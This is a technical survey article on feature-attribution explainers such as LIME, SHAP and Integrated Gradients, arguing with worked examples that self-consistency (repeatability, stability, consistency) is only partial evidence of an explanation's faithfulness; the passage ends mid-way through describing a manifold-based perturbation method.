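# Self-consistency of feature-attribution explanations as a measure of their correctness

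## Feature attributions and what makes one correct

A feature attribution is a list of numbers giving each input feature's share in one particular output of a machine-learning model. The features may be columns of a table, words of a text or pixels of an image. Developers use attributions to find out whether a model depends on something irrelevant, and a doctor might use one to see whether a diagnosis rests on medical evidence. Attributions may also gain a legal use. US law requires creditors to give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the rejection, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed taking those reasons from attributions. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines this case in detail.

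Methods that produce attributions are called explainers. Dozens exist, but for almost any model worth explaining, nobody knows the correct attributions to compare their results with. Researchers therefore often check whether an explainer returns the same numbers when they rerun it, change the input slightly or retrain the model. How useful this check is depends on what makes an attribution correct, which is easiest to see in a model whose workings are fully known.

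### A model small enough to check

Suppose a lender scores applicants by the formula

score = 2 × income + 1 × years in job − 3 × missed payments,

with income in tens of thousands of dollars. An applicant with an income of 3, four years in the job and one missed payment gets 6 + 4 − 3 = 7.

| Feature | Weight | Applicant's value | Contribution (weight × value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2 | 3 | 6 |
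| Years in job | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Missed payments | −3 | 1 | −3 |

The last column is the attribution most people would write down. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) note in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that practitioners debug linear models by looking at these products. The products add up to the score, and setting a feature to zero lowers the score by that feature's product (for the missed payment, whose product is −3, the score rises by 3).

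The column of weights is also a correct attribution, but it measures the effect of one more unit of each feature. The missed payment matters most by this measure, whereas income matters most by contribution. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, call the weights a local attribution and the products a global one, and say that people should compare the two kinds separately.

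A deep network has no single set of weights to read off, but most explainers in effect produce one column or the other.

### How the explainers work

The gradient is the closest analogue of the weights. It is the derivative of the output with respect to each feature, so it measures how a tiny change in that feature would affect the output. For the lender's formula, it is (2, 1, −3). The gradient goes wrong where the model's output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z for positive z and zero otherwise. The output rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 2, yet the gradient at x = 2 is zero.

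Their remedy is Integrated Gradients. It picks a baseline input x′ that stands for "nothing there" (a black image, say), moves in a straight line from x′ to the actual input x, and accumulates the gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \Big[\int_0^1 g_i\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)\,dt\Big] \cdot (x_i - x'_i)$$

Here g_i is the gradient for feature i, and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The attributions always sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. With a baseline of zeros, the attributions for the lender's applicant are (6, 4, −3).

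SmoothGrad, from Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, adds random noise to the input n times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy and averages:

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \epsilon_j), \qquad \epsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Averaging was used because an image classifier's derivatives can differ sharply between two images that look identical to a person. The averaged maps look cleaner, but they are not necessarily more faithful.

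*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works on convolutional networks, image models whose layers produce grids of activations called feature maps. It takes the gradient of a class score with respect to each map in the last convolutional layer and averages it over all positions to get one weight per map. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. The result is a coarse heat map, 14 × 14 cells for some standard networks.

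*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes LIME, a method that needs no access to the model's internals. LIME makes variants of the input by randomly switching off parts of it, such as words in a text or patches of an image, and collects the model's output for each variant. It then fits a linear model with only a few nonzero weights to those outputs, counting variants close to the original more heavily, and uses the fitted weights as the attribution.

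SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Imagine the features arriving one at a time in random order. A feature's attribution is the average jump in the output at the moment it arrives:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

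Here N is the set of all d features and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. An exact calculation needs about 2^d evaluations of v, so practical versions for general models evaluate v on a random sample of the subsets of N.

Unlike the other explainers, Anchors produces a rule instead of a number for each feature. It searches for a rule A, such as "no missed payments and an income above 5", under which the prediction almost always stays the same: P(f(z) = f(x) | A(z) = 1) ≥ 1 − δ for variants z of the input x and a small tolerance δ. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of explainers, treats Anchors as a boundary case because it gives no per-feature numbers.

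Two attributions can differ without either being wrong. Sarpong and Commey work through f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature one half. With the baseline (1, 0), it gives x₁ 0 and x₂ 1, because only x₂ differs between the baseline and the input. Methods can also disagree when they use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of zeros, where Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to x₁ and the Shapley value splits it evenly between the features. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". These functions are fully known, so more knowledge of the model would not resolve either disagreement.

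### Faithful, plausible, and right about the world

A loan officer might call an attribution wrong for largely unrelated reasons: it misdescribes the model, it accurately describes a model that relies on something foolish, or it simply looks odd.

An attribution is correct if it is faithful, and it is unfaithful only if it misdescribes the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) makes the independence explicit by defining plausibility as being convincing regardless of whether the model was correct or the interpretation faithful.

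An example from Ribeiro and colleagues shows why it matters to separate an explanation's correctness from its plausibility. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation of one prediction picked out words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. If the classifier did rely on these words, the explanation was correct and the classifier was at fault. A reviewer who judged explanations by whether they made sense would have rejected the one that revealed this fault.

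Jacovi and Goldberg worry more about the reverse case, such as a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the model reached that prediction. They also show that an explanation can be useful without being correct. If a system highlighted random content words whenever the model was right and random punctuation marks whenever it was wrong, users would learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though every highlight was false.

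They conclude from this that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who understood the model would not need the explanation. This is a little too strong as a general claim, since anybody can judge an attribution for the lender's formula, but it holds for the networks that people want explained.

### Why the right answer is usually missing

In principle, it is simple to test a model's predictions by comparing them with labels. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* that testing an explainer the same way would require the true explanation of each prediction, which a neural network does not provide.

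Human annotations do not provide ground truth, because an outline drawn around the object in a photograph marks the pixels that ought to matter, and the model may have learned to use others. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a picture of a cabbage butterfly in which Integrated Gradients also highlighted the leaf. The explainer could be wrong, or the network could use leaves to recognise butterflies. Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth, so they judged their maps by eye, asking for instance whether the highlights fell on the object. That is close to a test of plausibility, and they conceded that the speckle they were removing might have accurately reflected what the network does.

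Not knowing how the network works is only part of the difficulty, because even a function we understand completely, such as the product x₁x₂, can have several defensible attributions. Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is an incompletely specified requirement, because a reader can use the same list of numbers to predict how the output will change, rank the features, or select the top few, and the intended use has to determine which. An attribution can therefore be correct only as an answer to a stated question.

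Scores given to attributions have the same problem, which Hedström and colleagues call the Challenge of Unverifiability. To confirm that a measure has ranked two explainers correctly, one would have to know which is nearer the truth, and the measure is needed only because nobody knows that. In their opening example, which compares three explainers on a digit classifier, the plain gradient ranks first or last depending on the faithfulness measure. A measure's reliability can still be tested, meaning whether it holds steady under harmless changes and reacts to destructive ones, but a measure can pass these tests and still be consistently wrong. In November 2026, the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still described faithfulness as an open validation problem.

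Experimenters can get around this by training a model to use features they have chosen. In one protocol that Sarpong and Commey describe, experimenters plant giveaway words in the training text, verify that the trained model uses them, and then check whether an explainer ranks those words near the top.

### Measuring faithfulness by changing the input

When there is no planted answer, researchers test an attribution by altering the input and comparing the model's behavior with what the attribution predicts.

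Infidelity, from Yeh and colleagues, is the mean squared gap between the two. Let I be a random change that someone subtracts from the input x, and φ the attribution. Then

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi, f, x) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

and lower is better. For the lender's formula the weights (2, 1, −3) score exactly zero whatever the changes, because a linear model's output moves by weight times change. Now take a faulty explainer that returns (2, 2, −2), and let I set one feature to zero, each feature being equally likely.

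| Feature set to zero | Drop predicted by (2, 2, −2) | Actual drop | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Years in job | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| Missed payments | −2 | −3 | 1 |

The infidelity is 17/3, or about 5.7. Putting the correct contributions (6, 4, −3) into the same formula gives an infidelity of 96, because they already include the applicant's values and the formula multiplies by those values again. For a global attribution, the predicted drop has to be just the sum of the numbers for the removed features. With that correction, the contributions also have an infidelity of zero.

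The choice of I, the changes made to the input, largely determines which attribution has the least infidelity. Yeh and colleagues prove that the gradient has the least infidelity when the changes are vanishingly small and affect one feature at a time. When the changes remove sets of features with a particular weighting, the optimal attribution, once multiplied by the input, is the Shapley value.

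Faithfulness correlation replaces the squared gap with a correlation. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, fix a subset size, draw subsets S of that size, set the features in S to a baseline, and correlate the summed attributions with the drop in output:

$$\mu_F(f, \phi; x) = \operatorname*{corr}_{S}\Big(\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{[x_S = \bar{x}_S]})\Big)$$

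The subscript on the last x means that the features in S take their baseline values and the rest are unchanged. With subsets of one feature and a baseline of zeros, the contributions (6, 4, −3) score 1. The attributions (12, 8, −6) and (16, 14, 7) also score 1, because correlation is unaffected by scale and, when the subsets are of equal size, by adding a constant to every feature. Infidelity would penalise both. The faulty explainer's numbers, converted to contributions of 6, 8 and −2, still score 0.92, so the correlation can be high even when one feature's number is double what it should be.

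Deletion curves use only the order of the features. The experimenter removes them one by one, starting with the largest attribution in absolute size, and plots the output after each removal. Write x^(k) for the input with the top k features at their baseline. The area under the curve is then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{f(x^{(k-1)}) + f(x^{(k)})}{2}$$

and a small area is good, because removing what matters most should bring the output down fast. For the correct contributions the score runs 7, 1, −3, 0, with an area of 0.5. The faulty explainer puts years in the job first, which gives 7, 3, −3, 0 and an area of about 1.2. The weights put the missed payment first, so the score runs 7, 10, 4, 0 and the area is 5.8. An attribution with zero infidelity thus has by far the worst deletion curve, which is a small instance of a wider disagreement among measures of faithfulness.

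Removing features from a real network's input can also produce an input unlike anything in the training data, such as an image with a third of its pixels blacked out. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that the output may fall for that reason alone.

### Agreement of an explainer with itself

Self-consistency is easier to measure. It compares an attribution only with other attributions from the same explainer, so it requires neither a known answer nor a decision about what removing a feature means. But it doesn't directly check attributions against the model's behaviour, so an explainer that always returned (2, 2, −2) would be perfectly self-consistent.

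Papers on explanations use terms inconsistently. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, found that what one paper calls robustness another calls stability or even fidelity. "Consistency" is also the name of an axiom behind SHAP that has nothing to do with retraining. It is safer to distinguish these properties by what the experimenter varies.

Repeatability is how closely an explainer's attributions agree when it is run again on the same input and model. Any difference comes from the explainer's own randomness. LIME is the standard example because each run samples new variants of the input. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) studies the uncertainty in LIME's explanations. The plain gradient uses no randomness, so it is perfectly repeatable whether or not its attributions are correct.

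To test stability, the experimenter changes the input slightly and measures how far the attribution moves. For example, they might explain the prediction for one applicant, then for a copy whose income differs by a few dollars.

A consistency test compares the attributions that an explainer returns for the same applicant under two models. The second model is either the first one retrained from a different random start or another kind of model that predicts equally well.

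## Why repeatable explanations might be correct ones

Suppose a lender runs an explainer twice on the same applicant and model, and it assigns the missed payment a score of −3 the first time and −1 the second. The model did not change, so neither did its true dependence on missed payments, and at least one of the scores is wrong.

The general argument is short:

1. A harmless change leaves the true attribution where it was, or nearly.
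2. The explainer's attribution moves.
3. So the movement is error.

If the correct attribution doesn't change between two conditions, and an explainer's attributions for them are a distance D apart, at least one is D/2 or more from the correct one. Checking for such differences is therefore a sound way to detect a bad explainer. But a self-consistency score also rewards explainers whose attributions don't change, and this argument doesn't justify that. It would also have to assume that an explainer's errors differ from one condition to the next. An explainer that always returns (2, 2, −2) may make the same error every time.

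Whether the correct attribution stays the same depends on what changes between explanations. Rerunning the method on the same model and input cannot change it, once someone has defined what the attribution should measure, including the baseline. Adding noise to the input may change it, because a model can respond to different features on either side of a threshold. Retraining may change it completely, because the new network is a different function and may reach equally good predictions from other features. Two conflicting attributions could then both be correct.

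### How much of the error shows up in reruns

For reruns the limit of the argument is exact. Let t be the true attribution, φ the attribution from one run, and m the average of φ over many runs. Write φ − t as (φ − m) + (m − t), square it and take the average. The cross term vanishes because φ − m averages zero, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\phi - t\|^2 = \underbrace{\|m - t\|^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|\phi - m\|^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

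The mean squared distance between two independent runs is twice the variance and does not depend on t. Comparing reruns therefore measures the variance but gives no information about the bias.

If a model outputs twice its first feature and ignores its second, the true contributions at the input (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, are t = (2, 0). Suppose an explainer splits the credit evenly, so its runs average (1, 1), with a standard deviation of 0.1 for each feature. The variance is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 and the squared bias is 1² + 1² = 2, so comparing runs would not reveal about 99% of the expected squared error. Averaging 100 runs would cut the variance to 0.0002 but leave the expected squared error at 2.0002. An explainer with the same scatter around (2, 0) would be equally repeatable, with an expected squared error of only 0.02.

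The error is still at least as large as the variance, so poor repeatability is a good reason to reject an explainer. How strongly good repeatability indicates correctness depends on the size of the bias, which differs a lot between explainers.

### KernelSHAP, where nearly all the error is variance

KernelSHAP, a sampling version of SHAP, estimates the Shapley values by weighted linear regression. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, ran it 250 times on one prediction about a person's income, split its error into the same two terms, and found that almost all of it was variance. They then checked 100 predictions from each of three datasets, using 256 sampled subsets per run. The average bias rounded to 0.0000 on all three, while the variance was between 0.0002 and 0.0007. They also proved that the estimates converge to the exact Shapley values as the sample grows.

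Under these conditions, the more repeatable of two estimators is also the more accurate. Covert and Lee devised a provably unbiased version of KernelSHAP, but its variance on the income data was 0.0208, about 30 times that of the original, and they recommend the original. Sampling each subset together with its complement reduced the original's variance further, to 0.0001.

The variance falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of samples, so halving the typical spread between runs takes four times as many samples. *Shapley Values* (2025) confirms this decline across repeated runs and finds that a theoretical formula for the spread is already accurate at n = 256. Covert and Lee use the relationship in a stopping rule, under which sampling continues until every feature's attribution has a standard deviation below, say, 1% of the gap between the largest and smallest attributions.

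The error here is relative to the Shapley values of one game, in which absent features take values drawn from the data. A user who wants absent features set to zero needs different Shapley values, and KernelSHAP would converge just as well to the wrong ones. Sarpong and Commey trace many attribution failures to unstated choices like this. A rerun repeats the same choice, so agreement between runs doesn't show that the choice was right.

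### LIME, where the runs can settle on a wrong answer

LIME has a worse record on repeatability. *S-LIME* (2021) reports that when LIME was run 100 times on a single case from a breast cancer dataset, only three features appeared consistently in the top five. In *BayLIME*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) ran LIME three times, with 100 variants each, to explain why an image classifier labelled a photo "Bernese mountain dog", and got three visibly different answers. In their set-up, an application that needed a response within 20 seconds would not have had time for many more variants. Using more variants improves repeatability, but *S-LIME* points out that it is hard to know how many are enough without running the repeats.

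Researchers measure the repeatability of explanations in several ways. A catalogue of explanation metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists the fraction of runs that return identical explanations and various distances between runs. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) requires only that repeated explanations be statistically equal. Zhao and colleagues use Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (no agreement among rankings) to 1 (complete agreement). W ignores the sizes of the attributions, so they add a second measure that weights the spread in each feature's rank by the feature's importance.

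Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, take the rank correlation between every pair of R runs and average it:

$$\frac{2}{R(R-1)}\sum_{a<b}\rho_s\big(\phi^{(a)}, \phi^{(b)}\big)$$

Here ρ_s is Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two runs rank the regions of an image in the same order. The experiment kept the model, a classifier of scanned documents, fixed and varied only how LIME divided each page into regions. Besides repeatability, it measured deletion and insertion curves. An insertion curve starts from a fully masked page and restores the regions in order of importance.

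| Regions | Repeatability | Insertion area (higher is better) | Deletion area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches of similar pixels (Quickshift) | 0.432 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| Patches of similar pixels (SLIC) | 0.792 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Boxes around text | 0.933 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| Boxes around text, plus the background as one region | 0.875 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.589 | 0.126 |

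Repeatability is some guide here. Text boxes beat both kinds of pixel patch on every measure, and they were better at exposing a known shortcut, the identification codes printed on many of the documents. In a check of 60 documents, LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15, and LIME with SLIC patches put it in the top five for only 5 of those 15. But the grid was the most repeatable and not the most faithful, and adding the background to the text boxes gave explanations that were more repeatable than SLIC's and did much worse on both curves. (The curves are not quite like for like, since masking a sixteenth of the page is a bigger change than masking a small patch.)

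Some of the grid's repeatability probably comes from having only 16 numbers to estimate. Telnoff and colleagues found that agreement rose as they increased the number of variants from 100 to 8,000, and that it rose more slowly when there were more regions. But a grid this coarse cannot separate an identification code from whatever else is in the same square.

*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives what LIME's runs converge to in a version for tabular data. This version sorts each feature's values into bins and records only whether a variant falls in the same bin as the input. When the model is linear, the coefficients approach fixed limits as the number of variants, n, grows, with a gap that shrinks like 1/√n. Each limit is the model's gradient for that feature multiplied by a factor that depends on the bandwidth, a setting that controls how quickly LIME discounts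 variants far from the input.

That is mostly favorable to LIME, but the factor can be zero. For a feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an input value of 0.5, the default four bins and a bandwidth of about 0.7, the formula gives a coefficient of exactly zero, however strongly the model depends on the feature. Drawing more variants then only makes the runs agree more closely on zero. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows that a coefficient can also change sign as the bandwidth varies, though it judges the default bandwidth to be large enough to be satisfactory.

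LIME explanations also depend on the choice of reference values, which stand in for the switched-off parts of an input. *GLIME* (2023) compares explanations that use different reference values. Even with more than 2,000 samples, their lists of top features overlapped by less than 0.7 on the Jaccard index (shared features divided by all features on either list). More sampling cannot make these explanations agree, because each reference leads them to converge to a different result. In text models, *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) finds that explainers favour certain types and positions of words, in patterns too systematic to be random noise.

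Zhao and colleagues increase repeatability directly by averaging LIME's estimate with a prior estimate, which might come from another explainer. Giving a fixed prior half the weight cuts the variance to a quarter, so the runs agree more closely whether the prior is right or wrong. They report that fidelity improved as well, which is plausible when the prior contains real information about the model.

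### When the truth moves too

Once the input or the model changes, the bias and variance formula no longer applies, because there is more than one truth. Let t and t′ be the true attributions before and after the change, and e and e′ the explainer's errors. Each attribution is truth plus error, so

$$\phi' - \phi = (t' - t) + (e' - e)$$

Consistency scores for retrained models and stability scores such as max-sensitivity measure the left-hand side. An error common to both conditions cancels out, as the bias did in the reruns. Unlike in the reruns, however, a large change can be legitimate, and a small one can mean that the explainer missed a real difference between the conditions.

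If we want the gradient as the attribution for f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂), the correct explanation at (1.01, 1) is (1, 0). Lowering x₁ by 0.02 changes the output only from 1.01 to 1, but it changes the gradient to (0, 1). A perfectly faithful explainer therefore looks very unstable between these inputs. An explainer that returns (½, ½) is wrong at both inputs, yet it looks perfectly stable because the change in its error exactly offsets the change in the true gradient.

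Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, found that real models can predict the same label for two similar sentences while relying on different words. They could not use an explainer to detect this, because they were questioning whether explainers are reliable, so they built a sentiment classifier in two stages. An extractor picks about 20% of the words in a sentence, and the classifier sees only those words. They then searched for synonym swaps that kept the predicted label but changed the chosen words as much as possible. When they swapped up to 10% of the words, 31.8% of the sentences had a version in which none of the chosen words overlapped with the original ones, even counting synonyms as the same word. When they swapped up to 20%, the figure rose to 50.5%. An explainer that gave both sentences in such a pair the same attributions would have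 to be wrong about at least one of them.

These are worst cases found by adversarial search, so we can infer little from them about how often a random typo changes what a model relies on. They do show that an unchanged label is weak evidence of unchanged reasoning. As Ju and colleagues note, a two-class model that reasoned at random would keep its label half the time. In *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021) also require the model's score to stay within a small tolerance. They still concede that a low stability score could come from the model rather than the explainer.

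### The case for trusting robust explanations

Lee, Liu and colleagues give the most direct recent defence of the link in their May 2026 position paper, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. They want developers to evaluate models by their internal mechanisms as well as their outputs, and argue that this requires explanations that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Their case for reproducibility starts from the argument above, that a method's findings may be noise if it does not find the same mechanism across runs and under small perturbations. They also claim that a robust interpretation "should help uncover causally faithful explanations", and that trustworthy explanations should share common themes even when they come from different methods.

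Repeatability is evidence of correctness only if two assumptions hold. The same mechanism must drive the model's behaviour in all the conditions compared, so that the change in the correct explanation, t′ − t, is close to zero. Wrong explanations must also change between those conditions, so that the change in error, e′ − e, is not close to zero. Similarly, agreement between methods is evidence only if the methods don't share their errors.

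Lee and colleagues cite Yin and colleagues as evidence that robustness works, but Yin and colleagues did not test this. They adopted stability as one notion of faithfulness and found that it often disagreed with others. When they explained a language model's classifications of Yelp reviews, LIME was best at finding words whose removal hurt the prediction (0.511) but had a stability of only 0.002. The most stable explainer (0.832) scored 0.285 on removal. Random attributions came last on both measures, so stability did at least identify pure noise. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) similarly reports that Integrated Gradients produced stable attributions but weak deletion curves on small images.

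The position paper's case is stronger where it requires more than agreement between reruns. Its standard of reproducibility includes holding up on inputs unlike the training data, and testing under a wider range of conditions gives errors more chances to show. However, the changes that reveal the most errors are often the ones under which we can least assume that the correct explanation stays the same. For example, an explainer that favors the first word of a sentence will do so on every rerun. Reordering the sentence would expose this bias, but it may also change which words the model uses.

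Lee and colleagues call reproducibility necessary but not sufficient. In their example, a model translating an English sentence about a doctor into Spanish must choose a gender, and one neuron drives the choice of the masculine form. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, "this neuron detects doctors" and "this neuron detects men" fit equally well, and both readings are reproducible. Only the first would mean that the model infers gender from profession. A sentence about a female doctor could distinguish the two readings by testing a prediction against the model's behaviour, and agreement between explanations cannot replace such a test.

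## Stability when the input is slightly changed

To score an explainer's stability, an experimenter

1. chooses a neighbourhood, meaning how far a changed input may lie from the original,
2. draws changed copies of the input from that neighbourhood,
3. runs the explainer on every copy,
4. measures how far each new attribution is from the original one, and
5. reports the largest distance or the average.

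The model stays the same throughout. Every step involves a choice, and the choices can decide the result.

### The local Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that an explanation meant to hold around an input should stay roughly constant there. They measure departures from this with the local Lipschitz estimate, the largest ratio of the attribution's change to the input's change:

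$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2}{\|x - x'\|_2}$$

A value of 10 means that somewhere within ε of the input, the attribution changes ten times as much as the input does. Some features, such as the categories in a criminal record, cannot change by a small amount. For these, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola take the maximum over real test cases that lie within ε of each other.

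They used an optimiser to search for the worst copy of each input, with 200 trials per input, or 40 for LIME and SHAP because those explainers are slow. On a classifier of handwritten digits, every explainer's output changed substantially, and LIME's changed most, even with its shorter search. They also found two nearly identical versions of a photograph of a bull mastiff for which the gradient maps looked very different, although the network gave the breed a probability of 0.7308 for one and 0.7307 for the other.

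Some of the variation in LIME's explanations probably came from its random sampling rather than the change in input. The Lipschitz ratio divides the difference between two explanations by the distance between their inputs, so a small distance magnifies this random variation. If two runs on the same input typically differ by 0.1 and the changed input is 0.001 away, the ratio is about 100 even if the change has no effect. A stability test of a randomised explainer should therefore fix the random seed or average several runs.

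Yeh and colleagues drop the division. Their max-sensitivity is simply the largest change in the attribution within a radius r:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le r} \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|$$

Lower values mean a more stable explainer. Leaving out the division by distance matters for the many networks built from ReLU units. These networks are piecewise linear, so their gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the edges. As two inputs on opposite sides of an edge move closer together, the jump stays the same size while the distance shrinks towards zero, so the Lipschitz ratio grows without limit. Max-sensitivity measures only the size of the change in attributions, so it stays finite as long as the attributions are bounded. When the Lipschitz ratio is also finite, max-sensitivity is at most r times that ratio.

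Yeh and colleagues estimate the maximum change in the attribution from 50 random copies of the input, with each pixel shifted by up to 0.1. They first scale every attribution to length 1, so that an explainer doesn't look unstable just because its numbers are large. On ImageNet photographs, the estimated maximum averaged 1.16 for the gradient multiplied by the input and 0.93 for Integrated Gradients. These are large changes, since two perpendicular attributions of length 1 are 1.41 apart.

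Researchers still use these scores. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (November 2026) compares explainers on six network architectures using max-sensitivity, the local Lipschitz constant and a relative score described below. *DocXEval* (2026) applies max-sensitivity and average sensitivity to models that process several kinds of document input, and adds noise to each kind separately.

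### What the settings do to the score

The function f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂) is simple enough to show the effect of each setting. Its gradient is (1, 0) when x₁ > x₂ and (0, 1) when x₁ < x₂. Suppose an experimenter adds independent uniform noise between −r and r to both features at (1.00, 0.99) and compares the gradients.

| Noise r | Copies that cross the line | Average change in gradient | Largest possible change |
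|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 12.5% | 0.18 | 1.41 |
| 0.1 | 45% | 0.64 | 1.41 |

At r = 0.005 the gradient looks perfectly stable, but at r = 0.01 its max-sensitivity reaches the highest value possible for this function. As the noise grows further, the average sensitivity keeps rising while the maximum stays the same.

The measured max-sensitivity also depends on the number of copies. At r = 0.01 only one copy in eight crosses the line, so an experimenter who draws 10 copies has a 26% chance of missing the jump and reporting a max-sensitivity of zero. With 50 copies the chance is about 0.1%. *FRInGe* (2026) uses 10 copies and describes its score as a sampled approximation rather than a worst-case bound. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 copies on each of 32 datasets and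 reports both the average and the maximum, since a good average can hide one very large deviation.

Papers also use the name "max-sensitivity" for different quantities. Yeh and colleagues use the Euclidean length of the attribution's change unless they specify otherwise. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) uses the largest change at any single position, which is usually far smaller. *FRInGe* divides by the length of the noise, which makes its measure a Lipschitz ratio. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, uniform noise of up to 0.02 has a length of about 4.5, so dividing by it would make the same change in attribution look 4.5 times smaller. Max-sensitivities from different papers are therefore comparable only if the definitions and the scaling of the inputs match.

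Rank correlation is sensitive to different changes than Euclidean distance. If an attribution changes from (5, 0.02, 0.01) to (5, 0.01, 0.02), the Euclidean change is only 0.014, but Spearman's correlation drops from 1 to 0.5. If every value doubles, the Euclidean change is large but the correlation stays at 1. The better measure depends on whether the user reads the sizes of the attributions or only their order.

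The type of noise also matters. In an experiment in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026), shuffling feature values disturbed SHAP more than adding Gaussian noise or inserting medians. With this many options, a researcher could easily pick settings that favour a preferred explainer, even by accident. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) shows this for faithfulness scores, where small changes to common settings completely changed the comparison, and stability scores have at least as many settings.

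### Copies that the model treats differently

A numerically small change to the input may greatly affect the model's output. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, added uniform noise of up to ±0.05 to an image, and the classifier mislabelled about half of the noisy copies. At ±0.06 it mislabelled 85%, although the copies still resembled the original. A faithful explainer should often give such copies different attributions from the original. Many protocols therefore discard copies whose predicted class changes, but at ±0.06 that would leave only about 15% of them.

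Kiourti and colleagues also computed a standard sensitivity score on well-trained networks and on networks trained for only one or two passes over the data. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Integrated Gradients ranked last among the explainers on the well-trained network but fourth on the barely trained one. The explainers were the same in both tests, so the network must have affected the ranking.

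Yeh and colleagues found a larger effect on handwritten digits, where replacing an ordinary network with one trained to resist adversarial noise reduced max-sensitivity for the gradient-based attribution from 2.32 to 0.21. Within a radius r, the gradient can change by at most r times the network's greatest curvature there, so a drop like this is expected when training reduces the network's curvature. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) proves similar guarantees for SHAP and other explainers. The smoother the model, the higher the guaranteed probability that nearby inputs get similar attributions.

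A stability score thus partly measures the model, so a fair comparison of explainers has to use the same model for all of them. But *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), also by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, reports that most explainers are unstable even when the underlying model is robust.

### Staying close to real data

Random noise also creates inputs that could not occur, such as a loan applicant with 1.04 missed payments. A model's behaviour on them is largely an accident of training, and so are its attributions. Real data usually occupy a thin region of the space of possible inputs, which researchers call the data manifold. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, try to keep the changed copies inside it:

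1. They divide the validation data into clusters of about ten cases, each represented by a central member called a medoid.
2. For a given input, they find its cluster and randomly pick one of the medoids nearest to that cluster's own, by default from the nearest five.
3. They move the numerical features a little of the way towards that medoid, about 5% by default, and copy each categorical feature from it with a small probability.
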